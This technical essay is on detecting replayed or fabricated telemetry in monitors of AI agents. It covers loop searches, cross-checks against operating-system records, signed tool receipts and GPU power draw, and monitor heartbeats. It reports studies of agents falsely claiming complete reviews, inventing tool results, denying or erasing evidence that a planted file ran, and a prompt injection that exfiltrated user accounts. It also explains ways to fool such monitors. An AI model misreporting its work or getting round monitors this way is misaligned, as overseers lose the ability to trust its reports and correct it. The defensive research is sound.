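The measures that protect reasoning against tampering also make it harder for outsiders to test whether a model's answers depend on that reasoning. Anthropic's customers can't edit a thinking block, and on models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 they can't turn reasoning off for comparison. They can change the input, but they see the effect on the reasoning only through a summary. Outside tool use, they can also omit the reasoning from earlier turns and see whether later answers change, which is a crude test of whether the model relies on it. Only the provider, or an auditor with access to the raw text, can test the current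 turn more closely.

Intervention tests measure how a model usually behaves, whereas a nonce checks one particular message. A score of 0.8 on science questions doesn't prove that the reasoning in Thursday's payroll session led to Thursday's payment. An operator with access to the model's weights could test that transcript directly. The operator could give the model the stored request and reasoning 20 times, recording the action it chooses each time without executing it, then repeat this with the reasoning cut off halfway or replaced by filler. If the model chooses the payment in 19 of 20 runs with the full reasoning and in 3 of 20 without it, the text is a good explanation of the action. If it chooses the payment 19 times in every version, the monitor should give the stated reasons little weight.

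This would show that the text can lead this model to make the payment, but not that it did so on Thursday. Reasoning saved from an earlier, similar payment might also pass, so the operator would still need separate evidence of when the model wrote the text.

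## Finding loops from the signal alone

Most of the checks so far need something besides the signal, such as a nonce in the record, a random signal in the commands or a copy of the model's weights. An operator who has none of these can still look for a loop by searching the signal for repeats. The search needs only stored data, so it also works on old logs. It suits pressure sensors and cameras, whose readings almost never repeat exactly. Language models and agents often repeat themselves even when nothing is being replayed, so for them the search would mostly produce false alarms.

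### Hashes, similarity scores and autocorrelation

The simplest detector cuts the signal into windows, hashes each one and raises an alert if that hash is already in its store. The windows should overlap. Suppose a loop is 210 readings long and the detector hashes separate blocks of 100 readings. The blocks line up with the loop again only after 2,100 readings, so the first match comes at reading 2,200. A detector that starts a new window at every reading finds the loop at reading 310.

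For agents, *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a repeat if the same tool call, ignoring differences in formatting, has already produced the same result in that run. For reasoning text, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if any string of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) appears at least 20 times.

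One changed digit defeats a hash. Near-duplicate matching instead computes a similarity score and raises an alert above a threshold. For two lists of activations, a common score is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are equal or proportional:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For two sequences of tool calls, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, uses

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

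The sequences "search, open, edit, test" and "search, open, read, edit, test" differ by one inserted call, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Exact matching would treat them as unrelated, a weakness that *GraphACM* (2026) points out.

Autocorrelation compares a whole signal with a copy of itself shifted by k readings:

r(k) = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+k) − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the reading at time t and x̄ is the average. The upper sum runs from t = 1 to n − k, and the lower one from 1 to n. r(k) is close to 1 if high readings tend to come k steps after other high readings, and close to 0 if there is no relation.

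Stuxnet's recording of the centrifuge pressures lasted 21 seconds. If a sensor takes ten readings a second, one pass of the loop has 210 readings. After 28 passes, or just under ten minutes, there are 5,880. Every reading before the last pass equals the one 210 places later, so the autocorrelation r(210) is 27/28, or about 0.96. There are further peaks at lags 420, 630 and so on. In pure noise, 95% of the autocorrelations would lie within 0.026 of zero, so the peak at lag 210 would be unmistakable.

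Autocorrelation also works if an intruder disguises the loop by adding fresh noise. When the noise is as strong as the variation in the recording, no two windows have the same hash, but r(210) is still about 0.48. The method fails on a frozen signal, where every reading equals the average and the formula divides zero by zero. A separate test for readings that have stopped changing covers that case.

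### Why cameras and sensors rarely repeat exactly

Real sensors add a little random noise to every reading. Suppose that, whatever came before, no single value of the next reading has a probability above p. The chance that a new stretch of T readings exactly matches one particular earlier stretch is then at most p^T. If the detector compares it with N earlier stretches, the chance of any match is at most

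N p^T

With p = 1/2 and T = 210, p^T is about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴. Even if the detector compares a stretch with a year of readings at ten per second, the bound is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵. An exact match therefore almost certainly means that someone or something copied the data.

The bound depends on the noise surviving in the record. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees in a steady room might show the same value 99% of the time. Then p is 0.99 and p^T is about 0.12, so a repeat could easily occur without a replay.

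Video investigators use the same reasoning to look for frame duplication, in which someone copies frames to another point in a recording to cover up an event. According to *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (Nagothu, Schwell and colleagues, 2019), most algorithms extract features from a short stretch and look for similar stretches in the stored footage. They usually need similarity scores because recompression slightly changes the copied frames. The search takes a lot of computation, so investigators tend to run it after the event.

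Loops are hardest to find in quiet scenes, because two genuine minutes of an empty corridor also look alike. Nagothu and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. A program on a small computer inside the camera kept a recent recording of the scene without movement or noise, and made a new one whenever the lighting changed or an object moved. When the intruder's face came into view, the program replaced the live picture with the recording.

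Camera sensors also leave a fixed pattern of small errors in every picture, which can identify the camera. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reviews a method that used this pattern to catch more than 98% of forgeries in which someone had enlarged the picture to crop out an edge. But as Nagothu and colleagues note, the pattern doesn't help against a replay from the same camera, because the recording has the right pattern too. They propose comparing the trace of the mains frequency in the recording with the power grid's frequency. That check needs a second source of evidence, as do checks that compare the picture with Wi-Fi signals.

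### Honest repeats in AI systems

A language model's text has no sensor noise. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so in theory the same prompt always produces the same reply. In practice, the replies can vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

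A rule that flags any reply identical to an earlier one would flag 920 of the 1,000 replies, passing only the first copy of each version. It would flag even more if it counted both members of a matching pair. Comparing shorter stretches would also flag more replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a detector that compared only the first 100 would flag 999. At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

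At higher temperatures, exact repeats of long texts become rare, but agents still repeat their actions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions at temperature 0.7. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, so 58% to 77% of runs repeated an earlier sequence. Yagubyan tested six models on 19 tasks at temperature 1.0. The models averaged 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool names per ten runs, but fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly.

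Near-duplicate matching can mistake new replies to the same prompt for replays. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that even different models often give nearly the same answer to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this, partly because 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt exceeded the original paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. A replay detector with that threshold would raise false alarms on a similar share of the pairs it compared.

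Ordinary software also produces repeated signals. Many services keep a response cache, which stores a reply and returns it when the same request arrives again, without running the model. With prefix caching, the model still writes a new reply. *Good to Go* (2026) describes an engine for recurring agent tasks that records a task's steps once and then replays them. If such an engine ran a job every hour, its telemetry would show a strong autocorrelation at a lag of one hour, even without a fault or intruder.

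Retries also create exact copies when an acknowledgement is lost. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, a standard for sending telemetry, calls re-sending in such cases a deliberate choice and the right trade-off, despite the duplicates.

Agents also repeat calls while they wait for something. Suppose an agent checks every 30 seconds whether a build has finished, and receives "running" 19 times before it receives "finished". The rule in *DeLoop* excludes repeated calls with new results, so it wouldn't count the last check, but it would count 18 of the earlier ones as repeats even though the agent was behaving sensibly.

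### Rounding noise as a mark of a new run

The 80 versions that He got came from the same rounding differences that complicate recomputation. The main cause is that servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size can change the order of the additions within each request. Another common explanation for the changing order is that the many cores of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, but He multiplied the same matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that rounding differences have an especially strong effect in reasoning models, where a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

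This noise could help a replay detector. Two genuine runs on the same text may produce activations that differ in the last digits, even if the replies are identical, so an exact repeat of every digit would suggest a copy. But nobody seems to have measured how often genuine activations repeat exactly on a busy server. On a server that handles one request at a time, the batch size never changes, so exact repeats should be normal. An intruder could also change the last digits of a recording at random to avoid an exact match.

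The noise is better evidence of which machine produced a signal than of when it was produced. Wimbauer and colleagues identified serving software and GPUs from a model's replies, and found that batch size and a request's position in the batch also affect the output. But the software and GPU usually stay the same from day to day, so a replay from the same server has the right traits, just as a replay from the same camera has the right sensor pattern.

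Operators can remove the noise, as He did by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that the batch size no longer affected the order of additions. All 1,000 replies were then identical. A test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, although He had done little to optimize the new kernels. The change makes recomputation easier, since a verifier with the same hardware and software can demand an exact match instead of allowing for rounding. But it also means that an exact repeat of the activations for the same text is no longer evidence of a replay.

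### Models and agents that are really stuck

Some repeats are real faults in the model. Pipis and colleagues found that all the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperatures on problems from a school math contest. Most models looped more on harder problems, and one small model looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones. Higher temperatures largely stopped the loops, but the small models still wrote longer answers than their larger teacher model.

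In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Models looped far more on these than on ordinary test questions. Some repeated digits, and others repeated whole sentences, often after several failed attempts to correct themselves.

Forgetting is one cause of loops in agents. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and found that it looped about twice as often when the software summarized its history to save space. In a separate test, the agent repeated its last call in 48.8% of samples when they removed the record of that call from its history, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports a much lower rate of repeated calls in 1,080 runs with agents that received assistance.

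| Source | Model and task | Runs with loops or repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, contest problems, low temperature | 76% |
| Pipis and colleagues | The 32B version of the same model | 37% |
| Pipis and colleagues | OpenThinker3-1.5B, contest problems, low temperature | 30% |
| Pipis and colleagues | QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
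| Duan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking, loop-prone problems | 4.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking, ordinary test questions | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B agent, full history | 29.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B agent, summarized history | 57.3% |
| *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* | Assisted agents | 3.1% |

Loop rates depend on the model, the task and the definition of a loop, so operators have to measure their own. Training also changes the rates. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that ended a loop over the one that continued it, its loop rate with summarized history fell from 57.3% to 6.1%.

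A stuck agent needs a new plan or a different model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested a fast model called Jev, which picks actions from a list without writing any reasoning. In one household simulation, Jev kept opening, closing and examining a microwave. Their program counts repeated actions in the same situation, and when Jev proposes one for the third time, a language model takes over for up to two actions. This raised the success rate in that simulation from 77.6% to an average of 98.6%.

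Giving the agent a new plan would be the wrong response to a replay, because the operator doesn't know what the agent is really doing. The operator can't rely on the monitor until someone repairs the signal path. A takeover can help identify a replay. If another model takes control and the telemetry continues exactly as before, it probably doesn't come from the running agent.

Yu and colleagues leave the step number and the growing history out of their comparison because both change even in a loop, which is also why those fields are useful to a replay detector. An agent that examines the microwave at steps 24, 26 and 28 is stuck, but if the records show step 24 three times, someone or something has copied them.

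Similarity between activations is less helpful for telling a replay from a stuck model. Duan and colleagues compared activations for the same token in successive rounds of a loop and found that cosine similarity rose to nearly 1, so a near-duplicate detector would raise an alarm in both cases. However, simple classifiers could distinguish looping activations from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy in the two models tested. If a signal repeats but such a classifier labels its activations as normal, a replay is more likely.

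### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and an intruder replays old telemetry in one of them. The company's detector flags sessions with repeated calls and results. Assume that it catches 99% of replays and flags 3% of honest sessions, about the rate of repeated calls in the assisted runs. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(replay | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.03) ≈ 0.0003

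The detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms a day and one real one. If each took five minutes to check, staff would spend 250 hours a day checking them. If the agents looped as often as Qwen3-8B did with its full history, there would be 29,000 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about one honest session in 100,000.

The detector's alarms are more reliable when the fault is common. If a bug replayed old telemetry in 1% of sessions, about one in four of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and operators could probably notice a sudden rise in alarms before checking any of them.

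### Fields that should never repeat

An operator can avoid most false alarms by testing fields that honest software never reuses. The assessments in the table, except for the figure from Yagubyan, are inferences from the causes of repeats described above.

| Field | When it repeats honestly | What a repeat suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Record counter within a session | Only when the sender retries the whole record | A replay, or a restored checkpoint |
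| Request identifier | Only when the sender retries the whole record | A replay, or a faulty identifier generator |
| Series of call durations in microseconds | Almost never, apart from retries | A copied record |
| Activations after any shared opening text | When the input is the same and the rounding happens to match | A replay, if the inputs differ |
| Long reply at temperature 1.0 | Rarely (under 5% in Yagubyan's tests) | A cache, or possibly a replay |
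| Reply at temperature zero | Often | Very little |
| Tool names | Very often | Almost nothing |

Timings have the randomness that text lacks, because the duration of a tool call depends on network traffic, disk activity and other programs. If no single duration has a probability above 1 in 100, the chance that 20 in a row match a particular earlier series is at most 10⁻⁴⁰. The operator has to record durations precisely, because values rounded to whole seconds would often repeat.

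A retry copies the whole record, including its identifier and counter, so a receiver that accepts each counter value only once discards both retries and looped records. The monitor therefore receives no new records during a loop, which an alarm for missing records can detect.

These fields are little help in detecting old data that entered before the software numbered the record. In the earlier example of a signed probe score, the signing program added a new counter and request hash to a score from old activations, so no field in the record repeated. In such cases, the operator has to compare the activations themselves with the inputs. Outside any opening text that two requests share, benign causes such as greedy decoding and response caches cannot explain identical activations for different user messages.

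### Replays with no period

An intruder who plays a recording once creates no loop. If the original stretch is also in the log, the same readings appear twice, but autocorrelation will hardly show it. A day at ten readings a second has 864,000 readings, and a single 210-reading copy raises the autocorrelation at its lag by only about 0.0002, while random variation is about ten times as large. A hash search of the whole archive would find the copy if the intruder hadn't altered it and the archive went back far enough. If the recording came from another company's system or a private test run, the archive would have no original to match.

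Someone can also cut a recording into pieces and play them in random order. Tayfor and colleagues describe similar tricks in video, where forgers shuffle frames or paste copies at random points. Shuffling the pieces would remove the peak at a single lag, but hashes of windows shorter than the pieces would still match.

A search for repeats would not find a fake signal that a program generates as it runs, without repeating anything. A language model could write a different, plausible log for every session, and a simple random generator could produce probe scores with the usual average and spread. The intruder would number the records correctly and invent varied timings.

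## Comparing a signal with an independent second channel

A fake signal that never repeats can still be exposed if it disagrees with other records of the same events. Suppose an agent's log shows a test suite starting at 14:03, while the operating system's records show only a program copying files to an outside server at that time. At least one record must be wrong. Corroboration means comparing two channels that observe the same events and should therefore agree on what happened and when. If someone replays one channel, its old events won't match the live events in the other.

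### Checking a camera against Wi-Fi

Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to security cameras in *SurFi*, with Wi-Fi as the second channel because most buildings already have transmitters and receivers. They decided against searching the video itself for loops because quiet scenes would cause too many false alarms. They also ruled out extra equipment, such as lamps that blink in a secret pattern, because the camera system would have to share a secret with the lamps. A moving person changes how radio waves travel through a room, and a Wi-Fi receiver can measure these changes as channel state information, a set of values for many narrow frequency bands.

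The system, SurFi, works as follows:

1. It watches the Wi-Fi signal for the start of a movement. It ignores the video at this stage, because an intruder may have replaced it.
2. It tracks 25 points on the person's body in the video and picks the one that moves most, such as the left wrist. From the Wi-Fi data it picks the band with the most energy.
3. From each of the two signals it extracts the start time, the end time and the main frequency of the movement.
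4. It gives one point for each attribute that agrees. Start times may differ by up to 2.5 seconds, end times by 2 seconds and frequencies by 0.25 Hz.
5. It averages the scores, which range from 0 to 3, over several movements and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

The researchers tested SurFi with four participants in one 4.9 by 2.6 metre office. The participants moved an arm up and down, thumped a table or clapped, at set rates of 0.6, 1 and 1.6 times per second. To simulate a loop, the researchers paired the Wi-Fi data from one activity with video of another. Genuine pairs scored between 2.5 and 2.8 on average, and mismatched pairs about 0.8. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, SurFi detected 36% of loops from a single movement and 98.8% from five movements.

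The choice of activities made the test easier. Participants started at a random moment within one ten-second period and stopped at a random moment within another. Two unrelated recordings would agree on the start time about 44% of the time and on the end time about 36%, for an average score of 0.8. The researchers measured the same average, so the frequencies can almost never have matched. The set speeds were at least 0.4 Hz apart, well over the tolerance. A loop showing the same activity as the live scene would usually match on frequency too and score about 1.8, much closer to a genuine pair's score.

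SurFi also depends on an intruder being unable to loop the Wi-Fi signal, which Lakshmanan and colleagues assumed because they knew of no such attack. An intruder who could replay the video and the Wi-Fi data from the same hour would produce a perfect match. The two channels must also cover the same space. The receiver picked up people outside the room, whom the camera could not see, when it stood 0.9 metres from the corridor, but not when it stood 3.6 metres away. The comparison also works only when someone is moving.

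### Four pairs of channels in AI systems

The table applies the same approach to AI systems. Its entries are inferences from how these systems work.

| Channels | What must match | Time tolerance | Who could falsify both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account and the operating system's records | Programs started, files changed, servers contacted | Under a second for a logged command; the whole session for a final report | Anyone who controls the operating system |
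| The tool log and the receiving service's records | Type, content and outcome of each request | Network delay plus the difference between the clocks, usually a few seconds | A service that cooperates with the operator, or a company that runs both |
| Reasoning text and actions | The step the model announces and the tool call that follows | No fixed time, but the reasoning must come first, in the same turn | The model, which writes both, or the runtime, which stores both |
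| Token counts and processor use | Amount and kind of computation | A few seconds | The operator, if the readings come from the processor's own counters |

### Operating-system records

An agent's log may show only the command that started a script, but the operating system handles every file the script opens and every connection it makes to a server. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records agents' activity at the operating-system level, where a monitor could see, for example, a script reading a user's private keys and uploading them.

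Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a system that matches such records with the agent's messages to and from its model. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs safely inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs capture the messages before encryption or after decryption. Others record when programs start, files open and network connections begin. AgentSight uses three clues to link a message to an event:

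- The agent, or a program descended from it, caused the event.
- The event followed the model's message within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command from the message also appears in the event.

A second language model then reads the linked records and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one case study, hidden instructions on a web page made a coding agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model recognized the attack. The paper has three case studies but no detection rate. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average.

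Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, measured a similar slowdown for AgentSight, 1.7% to 4.5%, and described an attack it would miss. An agent adds a script to the computer's scheduler and exits. The scheduler runs the script an hour later, after the time window has closed and in a process that does not descend from the agent. Their system, AgentLoupe, labels every file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. This let them trace such an attack back to the original conversation. AgentLoupe slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, and its rate of wrong or missing labels is unknown.

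Bühler and colleagues tested their system, AgentSpy, by giving an agent instructions that led it to run a malicious script. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy's fixed rules caught 14 of the 18. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 7 runs or in 25 harmless ones. All four misses involved the same attack, which added a hostile address to a project's settings but never used it. The researchers found no significant slowdown, but run times varied so much that only a large one would have been visible.

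None of these tests replayed an old log, but AgentSpy's results suggest when a replay would stand out. The system summarizes each run by the commands, files and servers the agent used. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than a set that included runs of another task. A log from an unrelated task should therefore match the operating system's records poorly. The comparison was easy, however, because the researchers always chose the other task whose documentation differed most. To detect a log replayed from an earlier run of the same task, the monitor would have to compare exact times, process numbers and file contents.

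All such systems rely on the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another eBPF monitor, explicitly assumes that the kernel and the hardware can be trusted, but not the software that runs the agent. An agent that gained control of the kernel could falsify both channels.

### Receipts from the runtime and from the service

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) compares an agent's answer with signed receipts for its tool calls. The runtime issues one receipt per call, with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts and the time. The model has no access to the signing key. If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the checking program flags the answer. It also flags any answer that cites a nonexistent receipt.

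Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, two thirds of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The program detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It flagged 4% of correct answers and took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones.

The published signature formula covers the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Anyone able to edit stored receipts could therefore change the result count from three to five without invalidating the signature. A verifier could still discover the change by counting the results in the original output, if the runtime had kept it.

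These receipts can catch a model that misreports a tool result, but not a runtime that signs a new receipt for an old result from a cache. *CATP* (2026), which describes a similar system, acknowledges that a receipt from the host computer cannot independently prove the host's honesty or the order of its actions.

The service that receives a request is a more independent source of evidence. Figuera proposes receipts signed by the service, and a monitor could match each entry in the tool log to a receipt by content hash. An entry without a receipt might be a replay, or the service might not take part in the scheme. A receipt without an entry would show that the log is missing a real request. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest, because if all of them cooperated with the operator, they could invent a consistent history.

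### Token counts and processor current

Records of a model's work usually include the number of tokens it generated. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could overcharge for hidden reasoning tokens by reporting a false number or by padding the reasoning with filler. Measurements of processor use could reveal a false number, since generating each token takes computation, but they could not reveal filler, since the model really generated those tokens.

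The measurements should not come from the provider. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a processor's usage counters are part of hardware the operator controls. *Token Inflation* (2026) similarly concludes that greater transparency cannot make audits of token counts reliable as long as the provider controls the evidence.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 processor. A program learned what the current looked like during declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating tokens). It scored overlapping five-second windows by how unusual they were and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold. The program detected all 188 complete episodes of training that Kimpson hid among the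 declared work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This setup resembles a replay in which an operator submits old logs of ordinary use while the processor trains a forbidden model. But the probe identifies only the kind of work, not the text or the number of tokens. If the operator submitted an old, harmless log while the same model wrote malware, the current would probably look normal, because the model generates tokens in both cases. On a shared server, the current also reflects all users' requests together. Kimpson's test model had only 168 million parameters, so the results may differ for larger models.

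The operator could also interfere with the recordings from which the program learns. When Kimpson included only token generation in them, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the processor was idle, which would be obvious. Contaminated recordings were harder to notice. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely, without increasing false alarms.

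### Reports of work that agents did not do

A mismatch between two channels doesn't prove replay, because agents' reports often contradict the records without any. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had agents based on 12 models review sets of files, then compared their reports with their tool calls. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not read every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

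The software that runs a model causes some invented tool results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that 13 mostly older models reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. In nearly all of these cases with full logs, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the runtime accepted the answer without running the tool.

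Models are also more likely to report bad data as real if the tool gives no warning. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), every tool call returned unusable data. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of trials, either by presenting a value the data didn't support or by inventing a reason for not giving one. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 18.6% when it returned expired data marked "ok". When the model first had to state whether the retrieval had worked, the overall rate fell to 0.87%.

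In other cases the action is real but the conclusion drawn from it is too broad. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked. The agent then reported that everything was clean, although the line showed only that the check had finished. A receipt for that command would be valid and would match the report. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared what agents said they had done with logs of their effects and found contradictions in 13 of 33 runs. It also notes that an action logged as completed may not have left the files in the intended state.

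None of this requires an intention to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports many self-serving falsehoods from 16 models in a long-running experiment, but no case in which a model stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so.

### Reasoning that doesn't match the actions

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, compared agents' reasoning, actions and final reports with a file-system monitor that ran outside the agents' environment. They placed a file named after a standard Python module in each agent's working folder. If the agent's code loaded the module, Python could run the planted file instead, which left a harmless marker on the disk. The planted file ran in 62 of 90 trials with 15 models.

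Of those 62 final reports, 49 didn't mention the problem. Three others denied that the file had run, although in one of those trials the monitor had recorded 19 executions. In ten trials the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker, so inspecting the disk afterwards would have wrongly suggested that the file hadn't run. In another trial the agent had saved its own report where the marker would have been, so the disk would have wrongly suggested that the file had run. The researchers caught this because they counted an execution only if the command history and the file-system records both confirmed it.

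The reasoning did not reliably indicate the actions either. In 29 trials the agent recognized in writing how the planted file worked, but the file still ran in 10 of them. One agent wrote that it should not run the file, then used a library that loaded it indirectly. In 8 other trials the agent expressed no concern but avoided the danger. In 6 of those, the agent was GPT-6 Astra, which always ran Python from outside the folder. Reasoning can therefore fail to match actions even when both records are genuine and current. Whether a model's reasoning drives its answers is a separate question.

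### How much a mismatch proves

As with repeats in a single signal, the value of a mismatch as evidence depends on how often honest sessions produce one:

odds of a replay after a mismatch = odds before × P(mismatch | replay) / P(mismatch | no replay)

In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, 622 of 1,140 runs, or 55%, ended with a misleading report. Even if a replay always caused a mismatch, finding a mismatch would multiply the odds of a replay by only 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If one session in 100,000 contained a replay, the chance of a replay after a mismatch would be only about one in 55,000.

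The runtime's log and the operating system's records should disagree much less often, because ordinary software writes both. If they disagreed in only one genuine session in 10,000, the same calculation would give a 9% chance of a replay after a mismatch. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate, but an operator could do so by comparing the log with the records in sessions known to be genuine.

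The number of mismatches in a session also matters. An agent that exaggerates its work may claim one test run that never took place, while the other 39 commands in its log match the operating system's records. If someone replays a log from another task, most of the 40 commands will have no match, and the operating system will have recorded many others missing from the log. Like SurFi, a monitor should therefore combine many events before it raises an alarm.

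### Two channels with the same weakness

A second channel adds little protection if the same fault or intruder can falsify both. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of falsifying each channel separately. If the two are independent, the chance of falsifying both is 0.01², or one in 10,000. Now suppose both pass through one runtime, which the intruder has a probability c of taking over. With p for the chance of falsifying either channel separately, the chance of falsifying both becomes

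c + (1 − c)p²

If c is 0.5%, the result is about 0.51%, 51 times as high as before. Almost all the risk now comes from the shared runtime, so making either channel harder to falsify separately would hardly reduce it.

Two channels can also agree because one copied the other. If a tool returns an expired account balance marked "ok", the tool log and the model's answer will contain the same wrong balance. Reports from several agents may not be independent either. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without checking them. A monitor that compared the main agent's report with a subordinate's would then find agreement even if the subordinate had done none of the work.

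Comparing two separate channels can fail to detect a replay if both are replayed together. If someone replays Monday's agent log along with Monday's operating-system records, every command will match. At least one channel therefore needs its own proof of freshness, such as a nonce that the operating-system monitor signs together with its latest records. If that monitor is honest and its records are current, an old log from a different session should not match them.

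## Whether the monitor itself is working

A nonce or a second channel helps only if a working program checks it and someone learns the result. Liveness therefore concerns the whole path, in which the AI system produces a signal, software collects it, a monitor scores it, and an alert reaches a person who can stop the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a path, from activation probes through a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation to human responders. If the path breaks at any point, no alert arrives, just as on a day without misbehaviour.

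### The silent alarms of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Earlier, at about 14:14, the alarm software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had locked up in an endless loop. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report by NERC, the reliability organization for the North American grid, explains why the support staff didn't notice. FirstEnergy ran no periodic diagnostics on the alarm program. Two servers failed later, but their failure didn't show that the alarms had already stopped. The staff restored the servers without fully testing the critical functions and didn't tell the control-room operators about the failure. Even if they had done both, they wouldn't have known about the alarm fault for at least 40 minutes, until 14:54.

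The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* reports that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators aware of the state of their monitoring tools. The alarm fault did not cause the blackout by itself, since poor planning, maintenance and coordination also contributed. According to BTW Media, the first high-voltage line to fail because of a tree went down at 15:05:41, and the collapse became uncontrollable only after another hour of line losses. A test alarm every ten minutes would have exposed the fault by about 14:24, about 40 minutes before that line failed.

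### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If a monitor sends one every 10 seconds and the receiver raises an alarm after three missing messages, staff learn of a crash within about 30 seconds. A watchdog timer, often in separate hardware, counts down and restarts the program without staff if it reaches zero. A working program keeps resetting the timer before that happens.

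Heartbeats and watchdogs can both fail to detect that a monitor has stopped monitoring. Many programs do several jobs in parallel, so one part can keep sending heartbeats after the part that scores activations has hung. A program stuck in an endless loop can also keep resetting its watchdog if the reset instruction is inside the loop. At FirstEnergy, the servers would have kept sending heartbeats after the alarms stopped, until the servers themselves failed later.

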